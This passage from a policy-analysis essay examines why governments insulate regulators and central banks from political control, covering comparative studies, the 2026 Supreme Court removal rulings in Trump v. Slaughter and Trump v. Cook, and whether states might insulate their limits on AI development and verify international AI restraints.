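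The estimate is close to zero but very imprecise. Going from the least to the most uncertain moment in the data could take an authority from 0.45 to anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.65. The figures are therefore consistent with an effect almost as large as that of market regulation, in either direction. The working paper also gives ART an uncertainty score of 0.77 in its text but 0.12 in its data table, so the measure may contain mistakes.

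Elgie and McMenamin suggest that politicians worry about their rivals only when an authority deals with something voters notice. They counted the words in *Le Monde* articles whose headlines named each authority. The broadcasting regulator averaged 209 words a month, the data protection commission 46, and the other 31 authorities 4.4.

The idea is plausible, and it would help explain why Moe found so much conflict over American agencies for workplace safety and pollution. But Elgie and McMenamin acknowledge that two prominent authorities are too few to test it. Independence may also increase press coverage, since reporters have more to write about when an authority can defy the government.

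The French result conflicts with Gilardi's less than it appears to. France had the highest replacement risk of his 17 countries, which puts it on the part of his curve where independence has begun to fall. The French study also includes only existing authorities. Gilardi tried a Heckman model, which estimates separately whether a country has an agency and how independent that agency is. Replacement risk and veto players affected only whether there was an agency. Among existing agencies, independence differed only between utilities and everything else.

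Gilardi does not trust this model's second step, because it shares too many variables with the first. If the second step is right, though, the two studies' results are consistent. Governments that fear their rivals are more likely to take regulation out of a ministry, but how much protection the new agency gets depends on the sector.

### Why do central banks follow the opposite pattern?

In 2007 Gilardi compared regulators with central banks in the same 17 countries. He expected similar patterns, because both explanations apply to the two kinds of body in the same way, but he found opposite ones.

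| | Regulators | Central banks before the euro |
|---|---|---|
| Higher replacement risk | More independent | Less independent |
| More veto players | Less independent | More independent |

One sentence in the article's results section reverses the relationship between replacement risk and central bank independence, but the abstract, introduction and conclusion all agree with the table. The pattern for central banks disappears after the Maastricht Treaty, which required countries that wanted to join the euro to make their central banks independent, whatever their domestic politics.

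The result for replacement risk contradicts Goodman, Cukierman and Lohmann, who had expected insecure politicians to free their central banks.

Gilardi first confirmed that the division was between central banks and regulators. He tested whether utilities regulators belonged with central banks instead, since investors' trust matters so much to both. Regulators of food, medicines, finance and other non-utility sectors showed the same pattern on their own as all the regulators together. When he combined utilities regulators with central banks, the effects cancelled out.

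He then offered two possible answers. One is that countries with many veto players also happen to have people who dislike inflation, which is hard to rule out with only 17 countries. The same objection applies to the studies linking independence to low inflation.

His other answer draws on Mark Hallerberg's work on federal countries and coalition governments. Where many parties or levels of government share control of economic policy, each has less influence over it. A party in a four-party coalition therefore gives up less by making the central bank independent than a party governing alone does. This could explain why countries with more veto players tend to have independent central banks, even if their governments have no need to reassure investors.

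Both answers concern veto players, so neither directly explains why central banks were less independent where replacement risk was high. One possible explanation comes from Dziuda and Pflueger, who later argued that a strict central bank helps governments win re-election. If so, independence may reduce turnover, and the lower replacement risk in Gilardi's figures would be a consequence of independence rather than a cause.

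Timing may also be part of the answer. Germany passed its Bundesbank law in 1957, before the period over which Gilardi averaged replacement risk, so his figures describe the politics that followed the law better than the politics that produced it. Most of the regulators, by contrast, date from the end of the period. The central bank results also rest on one bank per country, which is very little evidence for separating the effects of two variables.

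The puzzle still makes it hard to apply one theory to every insulated body. At the least, we cannot assume that a result about central banks holds for regulators.

### Complexity, blame and imitation

Some governments may insulate agencies because a subject is technically difficult, a reason that has little to do with either explanation. Elgie and McMenamin found some support for this. They measured difficulty by the share of board seats that the law reserves for people with relevant qualifications or experience. Going from no such seats to a full board of experts would move an authority from 0.45 to about 0.65, but this result is only weakly significant.

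It can also be read another way, because a rule that board members must be experts limits whom a minister can appoint and so itself insulates the authority. Governments that want an independent authority may adopt such a rule along with long terms and protection from dismissal, even if the authority's work is simple.

Governments may sometimes make regulators independent to avoid blame, which could explain some cases that the other accounts cannot. Gilardi gave the Swedish medicines regulator an independence score of 0.69 and the Spanish electricity regulator 0.44, although investors' trust matters far more in electricity. A government might want someone else to be held responsible for a dangerous drug. But if this motive were common, food and medicines regulators should generally be among the most independent, and they are among the least.

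Imitation seems to have been more important. In Gilardi's yearly study, the predicted chance that a government would create an agency was 0.03 when governments had already created 10% of the possible agencies in similar fields. It rose to 0.11 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%, with everything else held constant. Gilardi believes that independent regulators gradually became the normal way to organise regulation, regardless of what they achieved. Kathleen McNamara had made a similar argument about central banks, calling the usual economic reasons for their independence "rational fictions". Gilardi disagrees that such reasons are fictions, because liberalisation, privatisation and replacement risk still had effects after he allowed for imitation.

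His measure can't show why governments copied each other. They may have followed a fashion, or watched their neighbours' agencies and decided that they worked. Other influences that spread through Europe in the same years, such as advice from international organisations, could also explain part of the pattern.

Pressure from the European Union had an even larger effect. A 1997 directive required governments that kept ownership or control of a telecoms company to separate that role from regulation. Creating an independent agency was an obvious way to comply, though the directive did not require one. In 1999 eight of the fifteen member states still owned most of their main telecoms company. The directive raised the predicted chance of a new agency from 0.03 to 0.42.

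Telecoms regulators make up half of the utilities group, and a government may have created one mainly because of EU law. The sector pattern is therefore weaker evidence about national governments' motives. The commitment explanation may still apply indirectly, because the EU wanted new competitors to trust that governments would not favour state-owned companies.

### British telecoms under Thatcher

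Britain created its telecoms regulator, Oftel, before these European pressures existed. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984 and gave regulation of the industry to a separate office. Gilardi later gave Oftel a score of 0.74, one of the highest among the first 33 regulators he assessed.

Gilardi quotes Steven Vogel's 1996 book on regulatory reform, which attributes the decision partly to party competition. Vogel argues that each British party would like to place its own people in the bureaucracy and keep the other party's people out, so Conservative leaders wanted regulators that Labour could not easily take over. He adds that they also favoured separating regulation from policy on ideological grounds.

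This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but the circumstances also fit the commitment explanation. The government needed people to buy the shares and rivals to invest in competing networks. Labour opposed the sale, so a regulator that could resist a future Labour minister would have reassured these investors as well as protecting the Conservatives' policy.

The Conservatives did not look like a party about to lose power, either. They had won a large majority in 1983 and stayed in office until 1997. A later majority could have abolished Oftel, just as it could have reversed the Bank of England's independence. If the Conservatives saw the regulator as a defence against Labour, they must have relied on abolition being troublesome and embarrassing for a Labour government.

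### Appointing allies to independent agencies

A government that has given up formal control of an agency can still try to influence it by choosing who runs it. Ennser-Jedenastik gives an example from Portugal, where in December 2006 the energy regulator proposed raising electricity network charges by up to 16%. The Socialist government limited the increase to 6%, and the regulator's head resigned in protest. Two weeks later the government replaced him with an economist who had served as a junior minister in earlier Socialist governments.

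Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood for election for it or worked for its politicians. Allies made up 14% of appointees in the 20% of agencies whose leaders had the least legal protection, and 35% in the 20% whose leaders had the most.

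Countries differ greatly in how far they tolerate such appointments. Half of the Austrian appointees had ties to a governing party, while none of the Danish or Finnish ones did. But the link between agency independence and the appointment of allies remained after he allowed for differences between countries. With other factors held at typical values, the chance of appointing an ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to 26% near the top.

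One explanation is that ministers who will not be able to give an official orders later have more reason to choose one who already agrees with them, which turns the ally principle around. However, Ennser-Jedenastik's companion study of about 300 agency heads found no clear link between agency independence and party ties. Allies of the government made up 20% of heads in the least independent agencies, 29% in the middle group and 23% in the most independent. The two results may be compatible, because the companion study leaves out deputies and ordinary board members and these percentages are not adjusted for differences between countries. Still, the larger study's finding is less secure than it would seem on its own.

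In the companion study, the head of an agency of average independence was 3.8 times as likely to lose the job after one year if they had ties to an opposition party than if they had no party ties, and 1.7 times as likely after three years. In highly independent agencies, this difference disappeared. Few heads had opposition ties, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a party can appoint an ally to an agency with strong legal protection and expect that person to survive a change of government.

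A coalition that wanted to restrain its rivals would value this combination. An investor would find it less reassuring, since a regulator full of the government's allies may bend the rules for the government as readily as a ministry would. But most of these appointments came years after the agencies were created, often when different parties were in power, so they are better evidence of how politicians use independent agencies than of why they create them.

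### People and decisions in EU agencies

According to Ennser-Jedenastik, Arndt Wonka and Berthold Rittberger found in 2010 that EU agencies involved in economic regulation were more independent than other EU agencies. Gilardi had found the same sector pattern in his national data. The EU is a poor place to test replacement risk, though, because its agencies answer to the European Commission, the member governments and the European Parliament, and no single election replaces all three.

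In *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024) separate protection for an agency's people from protection for its decisions, as Selin did for American agencies. The European Medicines Agency and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre have the same total score, but the medicines agency has wide freedom over its priorities and procedures and fairly tight control over its staff, while the cybersecurity centre has the reverse. They found that lawmakers vary this mixture with the agency's task, to get the expertise they want without losing more control than they can accept.

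Gilardi's index adds the two kinds of protection together, so it may hide differences that matter to the argument over motives. A coalition that wants its appointees to outlast it mainly needs protection for people, while investors in a water or telephone network care more about whether a minister can overturn a pricing decision.

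## 2003 to 2026: American tests and the Supreme Court's removal rulings

Gilardi compared countries, while researchers in the United States have mostly compared agencies or points in time under one constitution. This avoids some problems of the European studies, because every federal law has to get past the same House, Senate and president. But it introduces another problem. Congress may insulate an agency because it fears future presidents or distrusts the one in office, and Moe described only the first motive.

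### Legislators who gave governors a veto

De Figueiredo tested his argument on the American states in a 2003 article. Most state governors have a line-item veto, which lets them strike out single spending items and sign the rest of the budget. Legislators lose power when a governor gains this veto, yet they agreed to it. He argued that legislators who wanted low spending would accept the loss if they expected bigger spenders to replace them. He found that states tended to adopt the veto when fiscal conservatives controlled the legislature but had reason to fear losing it.

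These conservatives resemble the weak group in his model, which acts while it has the votes. However, the veto, like the 1934 tariff law, gives power to another elected politician, and a governor may also favor spending. The result suggests that legislators will give up power to restrain their successors, but not that they would create an independent agency for that purpose. A state's lenders might also have welcomed the veto, since they had the same reason to fear the next legislature.

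### Do insulated agencies last longer?

Lewis objected to Moe, and to McCubbins and colleagues, that a later coalition may repeal the insulation. He reads McCubbins and colleagues as making a commitment argument, though one that doesn't involve investors. The House, the Senate and the president might all prefer a new policy, yet fail to agree on it because each suspects that the others, especially the president, will later push the agency their own way. A detailed statute makes their promises to one another believable, but an election can bring in people who never made those promises. In earlier work, Lewis had found that electoral turnover sharply raised the rate at which agencies closed, and that close to 60% of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed.

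His answer is that insulated agencies survive because Congress likes what they do. Suppose Congress wants a policy of 0 and will try to close an agency only if its policy is more than 4 away. Under a president who wants 10, an ordinary bureau might settle halfway, at 5, and Congress would try to close it. An insulated agency, over which the president has half as much influence, would settle at 2.5 and survive.

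Lewis tested this on all administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Agencies with features that limit a president's influence, such as fixed terms and party caps, had a significantly longer expected life than those without. He concluded that presidents were gradually losing control of the executive branch, because the agencies they could most easily direct were the most likely to disappear.

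A comparison like this has to separate the effect of insulation from that of popularity, because Congress may give the strongest protection to agencies that already have wide support and would tend to last anyway. Both explanations also depend on insulated agencies lasting, so the finding makes both more plausible but doesn't help choose between them.

Lewis is more definite. He thinks Congress insulates agencies mainly because it expects to disagree with the current president or a later one. In 1938 Harry Truman, then a senator, wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, rather than a cabinet department, to regulate the nation's waterways. "Transportation should be no political football," he said. Truman and his colleagues worried that policy would change abruptly with each new administration. A company deciding whether to buy barges would have had the same worry, so the example also partly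 fits the credible commitment explanation.

### Uncertainty about a single issue

Many American studies measure political conflict by whether Congress and the president disagree in general. This can misjudge the conflict over a particular agency, because two parties may fight over labour law for decades while agreeing about weather forecasting.

In *Issue-Specific Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation in US Federal Agencies*, Lavertu (2013) measured how much policy had swung and how much conflict there was in each field. He added these measures to well-known data sets on how much authority Congress delegates and how it designs agencies. The results were consistent with his argument that uncertainty about an issue leads politicians to insulate policy on it. His measures explained the data about as well as disagreement between Congress and the president did.

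This result supports the prediction that coalitions insulate agencies most where the parties disagree most. It also makes general distrust of the sitting president a less likely explanation, because that distrust should affect every field at once. But investors will also doubt the government's promises in a field where policy keeps swinging, so the result fits both political uncertainty and credible commitment.

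### Handing power to civil servants before leaving

A coalition can also insulate decisions without passing a law. American statutes usually give power to a political appointee, such as a cabinet secretary, who can delegate it to others in the department. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, report nearly 1,600 recorded cases over forty years in which appointees delegated consequential powers to career civil servants. Often the civil servant's superiors have no set procedure for reviewing the decision. Career officials at the Food and Drug Administration approve new medicines under such delegated powers. In 2016 the supervisor of the Tongass National Forest in Alaska used one to protect old-growth trees and hamper logging.

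It is puzzling that appointees delegate power to civil servants, whom they cannot easily dismiss, when they could instead take civil servants' advice or pass the work to a junior appointee. Feinstein and Nou argue that an appointee would often rather leave power with a like-minded career official than with the opponent who may soon have the appointee's job.

They collected every such transfer published from 1979 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and used campaign donations to estimate how far apart agency heads and civil servants were politically. Appointees passed down more power when the two groups had similar views, especially in the last months of an administration, before the other party took over.

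Of the American tests, this is the most direct evidence of a wish to restrain rivals. The political-uncertainty explanation predicts this timing, while credible commitment fits less well because a forest supervisor's new powers seem unlikely to reassure investors. Appointees who were short of staff as colleagues left would also delegate more work, but they would have no reason to favour civil servants who shared their politics. The ally principle holds only in part, since the appointees choose allies but give up control over them.

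But those forty years included only five changes of party in the White House, and civil servants who donate to campaigns may not be typical of their colleagues. The first Trump administration also fits the pattern poorly. It was openly hostile to the civil service, yet its appointees delegated more powers each year than appointees had in any year under Barack Obama.

The protection is also weaker than the protection a statute gives, because an appointee can usually transfer a power without inviting public comment or going through White House review, and a successor can presumably take it back the same way. But Feinstein and Nou argue that court doctrine and interest groups make reversal difficult in practice.

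None of these four studies tests the commitment explanation directly. A direct test would measure how much each policy depends on what investors, lenders or other outsiders believe, then check whether Congress insulates agencies more where that dependence is greatest. Gilardi's comparison of sectors came closer to this. The American studies measure conflict among politicians, so they can support Moe's account without counting against the commitment explanation.

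### Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, for-cause protection for the heads of American agencies rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling that arose from Roosevelt's dismissal of William Humphrey. The Supreme Court overruled it 6–3 on 29 June 2026.

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission had three Democratic members and two Republicans. The chair, a Democrat, resigned, as is customary, and in March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

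Chief Justice John Roberts began the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) with the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. He reasoned that presidents need subordinates because no president can carry out every law alone, and that voters can fairly hold a president responsible for those subordinates only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, and that the Court had confirmed it in 1926 when it upheld the firing of a postmaster.

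In 1935 the Court had avoided this conclusion by holding that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, not executive. Roberts thought nobody could still believe that. The commission enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases itself and sues companies in federal court, where it recently won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. He reasoned that any agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its leaders at will.

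Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the 1935 ruling. Within weeks of that ruling, the House had amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, to give the board's members the same protection from removal. Roberts answered that Congress had no legitimate claim to power it had taken from the president. He also denied that these agencies were free of politics, arguing that protecting them from the president tends to make them answer more to Congress. Lewis had also attributed the agencies' long survival to how well they pleased Congress.

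The ruling left the commission's powers in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. Congress can take the power back, but a president would probably veto the bill, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

For a coalition that fears its rivals, this can be worse than never having insulated the agency. In the workplace-safety example, a party that governed half the time preferred an insulated board to an inspectorate under ministers, because the board prevented 700 injuries a year and the inspectorate averaged 600. Suppose a court ends the members' protection but keeps the board's slow procedures. The board still prevents 700 when the party governs, but only 200 when its rivals do, an average of 450. If the party had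 foreseen a 40% chance of such a ruling, it would have had no reason to prefer the board.

### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to protect Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term ran until 2038. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. The loans dated from 2021, before she joined the central bank. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and five days later said he had fired her for cause. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. A district court ordered that she stay in office during her case, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

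In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three dissenters from *Slaughter*, rejected the government's arguments for removing a Federal Reserve governor. The government did not dispute that a president needs cause to remove a governor. It argued that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was enough, that courts could not review the president's judgement of cause, and that courts could not keep a governor in office while she sued. Roberts thought that accepting any one of these arguments would in effect let presidents fire governors at will.

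The Court decided the case on a narrow point of procedure. Before removing a governor, a president has to explain the evidence and give the governor a way to reply and a deadline. An exchange of letters may meet this requirement, but a post telling Cook to resign did not.

The ruling on keeping Slaughter in office also matters in practice. She and Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the NLRB, had won in lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended the orders that would have let them serve while their cases continued. A president who can remove an official for the length of a lawsuit may get most of what he wanted even if he loses.

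The Court set a "substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it. Whether misconduct meets it depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on a governor's duties. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, since the record did not contain the mortgage documents. Trump may try again to remove Cook if he first gives her a proper chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) adds that Congress could settle some of these questions by listing the permitted causes or setting out the procedure for a hearing.

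### The history of the banks

The government had not asked the Court to strike down the Federal Reserve's protection. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his dissent that the protection was unconstitutional, and Roberts replied with a history of American central banking. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and its directors answered to private stockholders. At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy free from political interference, and that the Federal Reserve follows that tradition.

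He told this history largely in terms of the commitment explanation. During the Revolutionary War, he wrote, Congress printed so much money that it realized it would have to "tie its own hands". Alexander Hamilton wanted private directors for the First Bank because they could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Hamilton also feared that mere suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted former treasury secretaries on why good monetary policy requires a commitment to long-term goals.

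The Court considered the protection lawful because early Congresses had made similar arrangements for banks. It did not hold that Congress may insulate every agency whose promises need to be believable, a rule that would also have had to cover regulators of pipelines and power lines.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Court had relied on history in *Slaughter* to lay down a rule that applies without exception to agencies that enforce the law against private parties, but in *Cook* it used history to support an exception. She asked how history could support both, whether all the Federal Reserve's existing powers had enough to do with monetary policy, and whether other agencies might qualify. She also thought the Court should not have decided the question, since neither side had argued it.

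Roberts has a partial answer, because in *Slaughter* he left room for functions that the government traditionally carried out beyond the president's control. This covers interest rates fairly well, since the Federal Reserve influences them partly by buying and selling securities, as a bank might. The argument is weaker for the Board's power to regulate private banks. Thomas pointed out that the First and Second Banks had no such power, and in *Slaughter* the Court had treated enforcement against private parties as plainly executive. The Court upheld the Board's existing enforcement powers. It suggested that Congress might not be free to add others remote from monetary policy, but did not say how to tell which powers are too remote.

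The Federal Reserve is more secure than the close vote makes it look. Only one of the four dissenters, Thomas, argued that its governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional. Barrett, Gorsuch and Justice Samuel Alito would have left that question for another case.

### Which agencies lost their protection

*Slaughter* directly concerns only the Federal Trade Commission. But dozens of agencies have similar removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes those protections as legally precarious. Sotomayor expected many of the agencies to come under the president's control.

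The standard example of commitment has therefore kept its insulation, while agencies that political uncertainty explains well have probably lost theirs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of Moe's main cases, is on Sotomayor's list. The parties have disagreed over labor policy since the NLRB was created, and the Court had already indicated in 2025 that NLRB members' protection from removal was probably invalid.

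But the Court did not divide agencies by the motive for insulating them, and some of the agencies that lost also fit the commitment explanation. Sotomayor's list also includes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sets charges for interstate gas pipelines and power lines. The owners of those pipelines and lines face the same danger as the investors in the water network, so under the commitment explanation the commission would belong in the same group as the Federal Reserve.

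Instead, an agency's best chance of an exception now seems to be a precedent from the founding era. A regulator of electricity, air travel or AI would struggle to find one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for such precedents when they consider other officials.

The rulings may eventually provide the direct test of commitment that the American studies lack. If legal protection for federal energy regulators reassured investors, pipeline companies should now pay more to borrow than comparable companies under state regulators, whom the president does not control. The effect would be hard to date, because investors could anticipate the change as early as 2025, and it would be small if they had never relied much on the legal protection.

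### The devices that remain

Congress can no longer prevent a president from firing the people who run most agencies, but it can still make policy harder for their replacements to change.

| Device | Legal position after June 2026 | Use to a coalition that expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection for agency heads | Lawful at the Federal Reserve; unconstitutional at the Federal Trade Commission and probably at most other regulators | Little outside the Federal Reserve |
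| Long fixed terms | Still in force, but a president can end them early | Allies stay only until the president fires them |
| Party caps | Still in force | A president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty |
| Senate confirmation | Lawful | Can block hostile appointees if the coalition still controls the Senate |
| Quorums and supermajority votes | Probably lawful | Can prevent new decisions but cannot compel them |
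| Detailed mandates and procedures | Lawful | Courts can enforce them whoever runs the agency |
| Bodies that only investigate or advise Congress | Congress may make them independent | Can publish unwelcome findings but cannot enforce anything |
| Job protection for civil servants | The Court did not decide | Like-minded officials may stay after an election |

Fixed terms and party caps now do little by themselves to insulate an agency. Sotomayor used the Federal Trade Commission to show how a president can evade a party cap. The president cannot fill all five seats with members of his own party, but he can fire the two members from the other party and leave the remaining three to run the commission.

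The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority rules, which would usually force the president's appointees to win over someone from the other party. Suppose a five-seat commission can have no more than three members from one party and needs four votes to issue a rule. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not issue any rules. The law would have to require four votes however many seats were filled, because otherwise the firings would lower the number needed.

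This protects some policies much better than others. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, so if approval required such a vote, a deadlock would keep new medicines off the market. Workplace safety depends on inspections, so a deadlock there would give an anti-regulation president what he wanted. A coalition that expects to lose therefore has a stronger reason than before to write laws that forbid an activity until an agency permits it. But the coalition's own agency might also be unable to act, even in an emergency.

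The coalition can also write more of the policy into the statute. Environmental groups did this because presidents could dismiss the EPA's administrator at will. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

An agency with its own revenue could now strengthen a hostile president. If Congress can no longer protect the agency's leaders from removal, annual control over the agency's budget becomes more valuable to Congress. A coalition that expects to lose the presidency but keep one chamber of Congress may now prefer an agency that depends on Congress for money every year, though it would once have preferred one with its own revenue.

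Passing power to civil servants looks more attractive after *Slaughter*, but it is also riskier. The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly remove lower-ranking officers or ordinary civil servants, and the law firm Jones Day, in *SCOTUS* (2026), expects the government to argue in future cases that presidents can. According to the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger told reporters that the majority's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

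Civil servants who believe their dismissal was political can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members had seven-year terms and could be removed only for cause. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep one member, Cathy Harris, out of office while she challenged her removal, and Sotomayor listed the board among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Even if the statutes that protect civil servants survive, a president who wants to remove the officials his predecessor empowered may now be able to choose the people who hear their appeals.

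## 2023 to 2026: would a state insulate its limits on AI?

A safety restraint is a state's limit on building or deploying AI systems it judges too dangerous, such as a rule forbidding companies to release a model until it passes a test. Both explanations of insulation apply to such limits, because the government that sets a limit may later be tempted to waive it, and its successor may want to repeal it.

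### A ban that companies do not believe

Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has a close counterpart in AI. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a company can give its new model a safe design, which costs an extra 3, or an unsafe one, which has an expected harm to the public of 6. The state announces that it will ban any unsafe model. But by the time inspectors can examine the finished product, the company has spent its money and other businesses have made plans that depend on the model. Banning it would then lose the state 10 in investment, jobs and perhaps military advantage.

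At the start the state wants the safe design, because society would lose 3 with it and 6 with the unsafe one. Once the unsafe model exists, the state has to choose between a harm of 6 and a loss of 10 from a ban, so it allows the model. The company foresees this and builds the unsafe design, and society loses 6 instead of 3.

A regulator who cared less than ministers do about the losses from a ban could solve the problem. One who counted those losses at half their value would weigh a loss of 5 against a harm of 6 and impose the ban. Companies would then choose the safe design, and the regulator would seldom have to act. Such a regulator resembles Rogoff's conservative central banker and has a similar drawback. Some companies will pay for the safe design and still produce a dangerous model by mistake. The regulator will ban those models too, for a total loss of 13, although society would have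 lost only 9 by accepting the risk. If more than 30% of careful companies failed in this way, society would do better without the regulator.

The regulator doesn't need complete protection from ministers. If an unsafe design saves a company 3 and a ban would cost it 12, the company will choose the safe design as long as it thinks a ban is more than 25% likely.

Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Officials may have relented because the companies fixed whatever was wrong, or because the restrictions were proving too costly. Since the talks were informal, the next company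 to release a risky model can't easily tell which reason it was.

President Trump has also promised not to restrict AI much. On 29 September 2026 he said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that believes him has little reason to expect a ban. The same day, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of their own directors read the auditor's reports.

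### Deciding before the company has spent its money

A state that acts early enough may not need an insulated regulator. In the example, the state would enforce the ban itself if it inspected the design while a ban would still cost only 5.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) develops a more general version of this idea. In its model, a company decides how quickly to expand a technology that it can't later shrink. People learn about the dangers partly by using the technology and partly by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it worries less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator limits how far the technology may grow in each period and revises the limit as evidence arrives.

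Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however reckless it is. They also prove that it is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. The regulator has no reason to abandon a limit later, because it sets each one at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself.

But their regulator wants exactly what society wants, and halting further growth does not waste money the company has already spent. A minister who has to halt a half-finished project before an election would be more tempted to let it continue. A speed limit therefore reduces the need for insulation but does not eliminate it.

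### Investors also want a promise

Companies that build AI also resemble the investors in the water network. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment, and once these are in place, the state could impose restrictions that make them far less profitable. A government that wants this investment has to persuade the companies that it will not restrict them too much.

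If the commitment explanation is right, a state might therefore protect companies' freedom to build AI rather than its own safety restraints. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a bipartisan House proposal that would partly do this by letting federal law override US states' AI laws.

An insulated regulator with a published standard could reassure the public that it would stop models that failed, and companies that it would not stop models that passed. It would need protection both from ministers who wanted to loosen the standard and from those who wanted to tighten it after companies had invested.

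Companies may even want the state to restrain them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models developers who build on one another's work, and finds that they can prefer some regulation to none because it lets each rely on the others to invest in safety. The plans for federal oversight of AI that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published in June 2026 are consistent with this finding. Established companies could also use such oversight to burden newcomers, and Thomas warns that they would want to influence which companies the rules cover.

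### When the audience is a rival state

A government may also restrain its AI companies in the hope that a rival state will restrain its own. Its promise of restraint is then much harder to make believable, because it could lose a great deal if the rival secretly raced ahead.

Suppose the rival gains 5 if both states hold back and loses 50 if only the rival holds back. It will hold back only if it thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the first state will cheat or override its own restraint. The company in the earlier example would have behaved safely even if it thought the state was 70% likely to relent. Moderate insulation may therefore be enough for companies but not for rival states.

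A rival must also be able to see the restraint, as lenders can see whether a government is keeping a fixed exchange rate. A foreign government would struggle to judge whether an American AI regulator was really independent of the president, or whether the armed forces were training a model without the regulator's knowledge. It could more easily check that a data centre was switched off.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that relies on this kind of evidence. Inspectors would continuously check how registered data centres were using their chips. If they could not be sure, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. But monitoring becomes harder as violations need less computing power, a problem *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines. Researchers can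 also find ways to get more from the same chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on such research.

Even a restraint that the rival can observe is worth little if a president can lift it in an emergency. Arms treaties usually let a party withdraw in one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the 1972 treaty on missile defences both let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, after the required six months' notice. Finke thinks states would be less likely to sign or obey an AI treaty they could not leave, and recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so the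 other parties would have some time to respond.

A notice period lets an honest state show that it is not secretly overriding its restraint, though it does not stop the state from overriding it. Insulation at home could do the same if lifting the restraint required a public vote in the legislature. Neither protects against a government willing to cheat. Finke assumes the parties could not shut down each other's chips, in which case the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation.

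The United States and China have not gone nearly this far. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither promised to limit anything. A few days later Trump said he had not wanted to do anything with China because the United States was ahead. As long as a leading state thinks this way, it has no promise to a rival that insulation could make more believable.

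### Is AI safety enough like monetary policy?

People who want independent oversight of AI often point to central banks. The analogy is natural because a politician may gain from allowing a risky model today, or from cutting interest rates before an election, and leave the consequences to somebody else. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed that AI companies give their own safety teams protection from dismissal and a separate source of money, like the Federal Reserve's.

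Formal powers may achieve little, as OpenAI's history suggests. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats.

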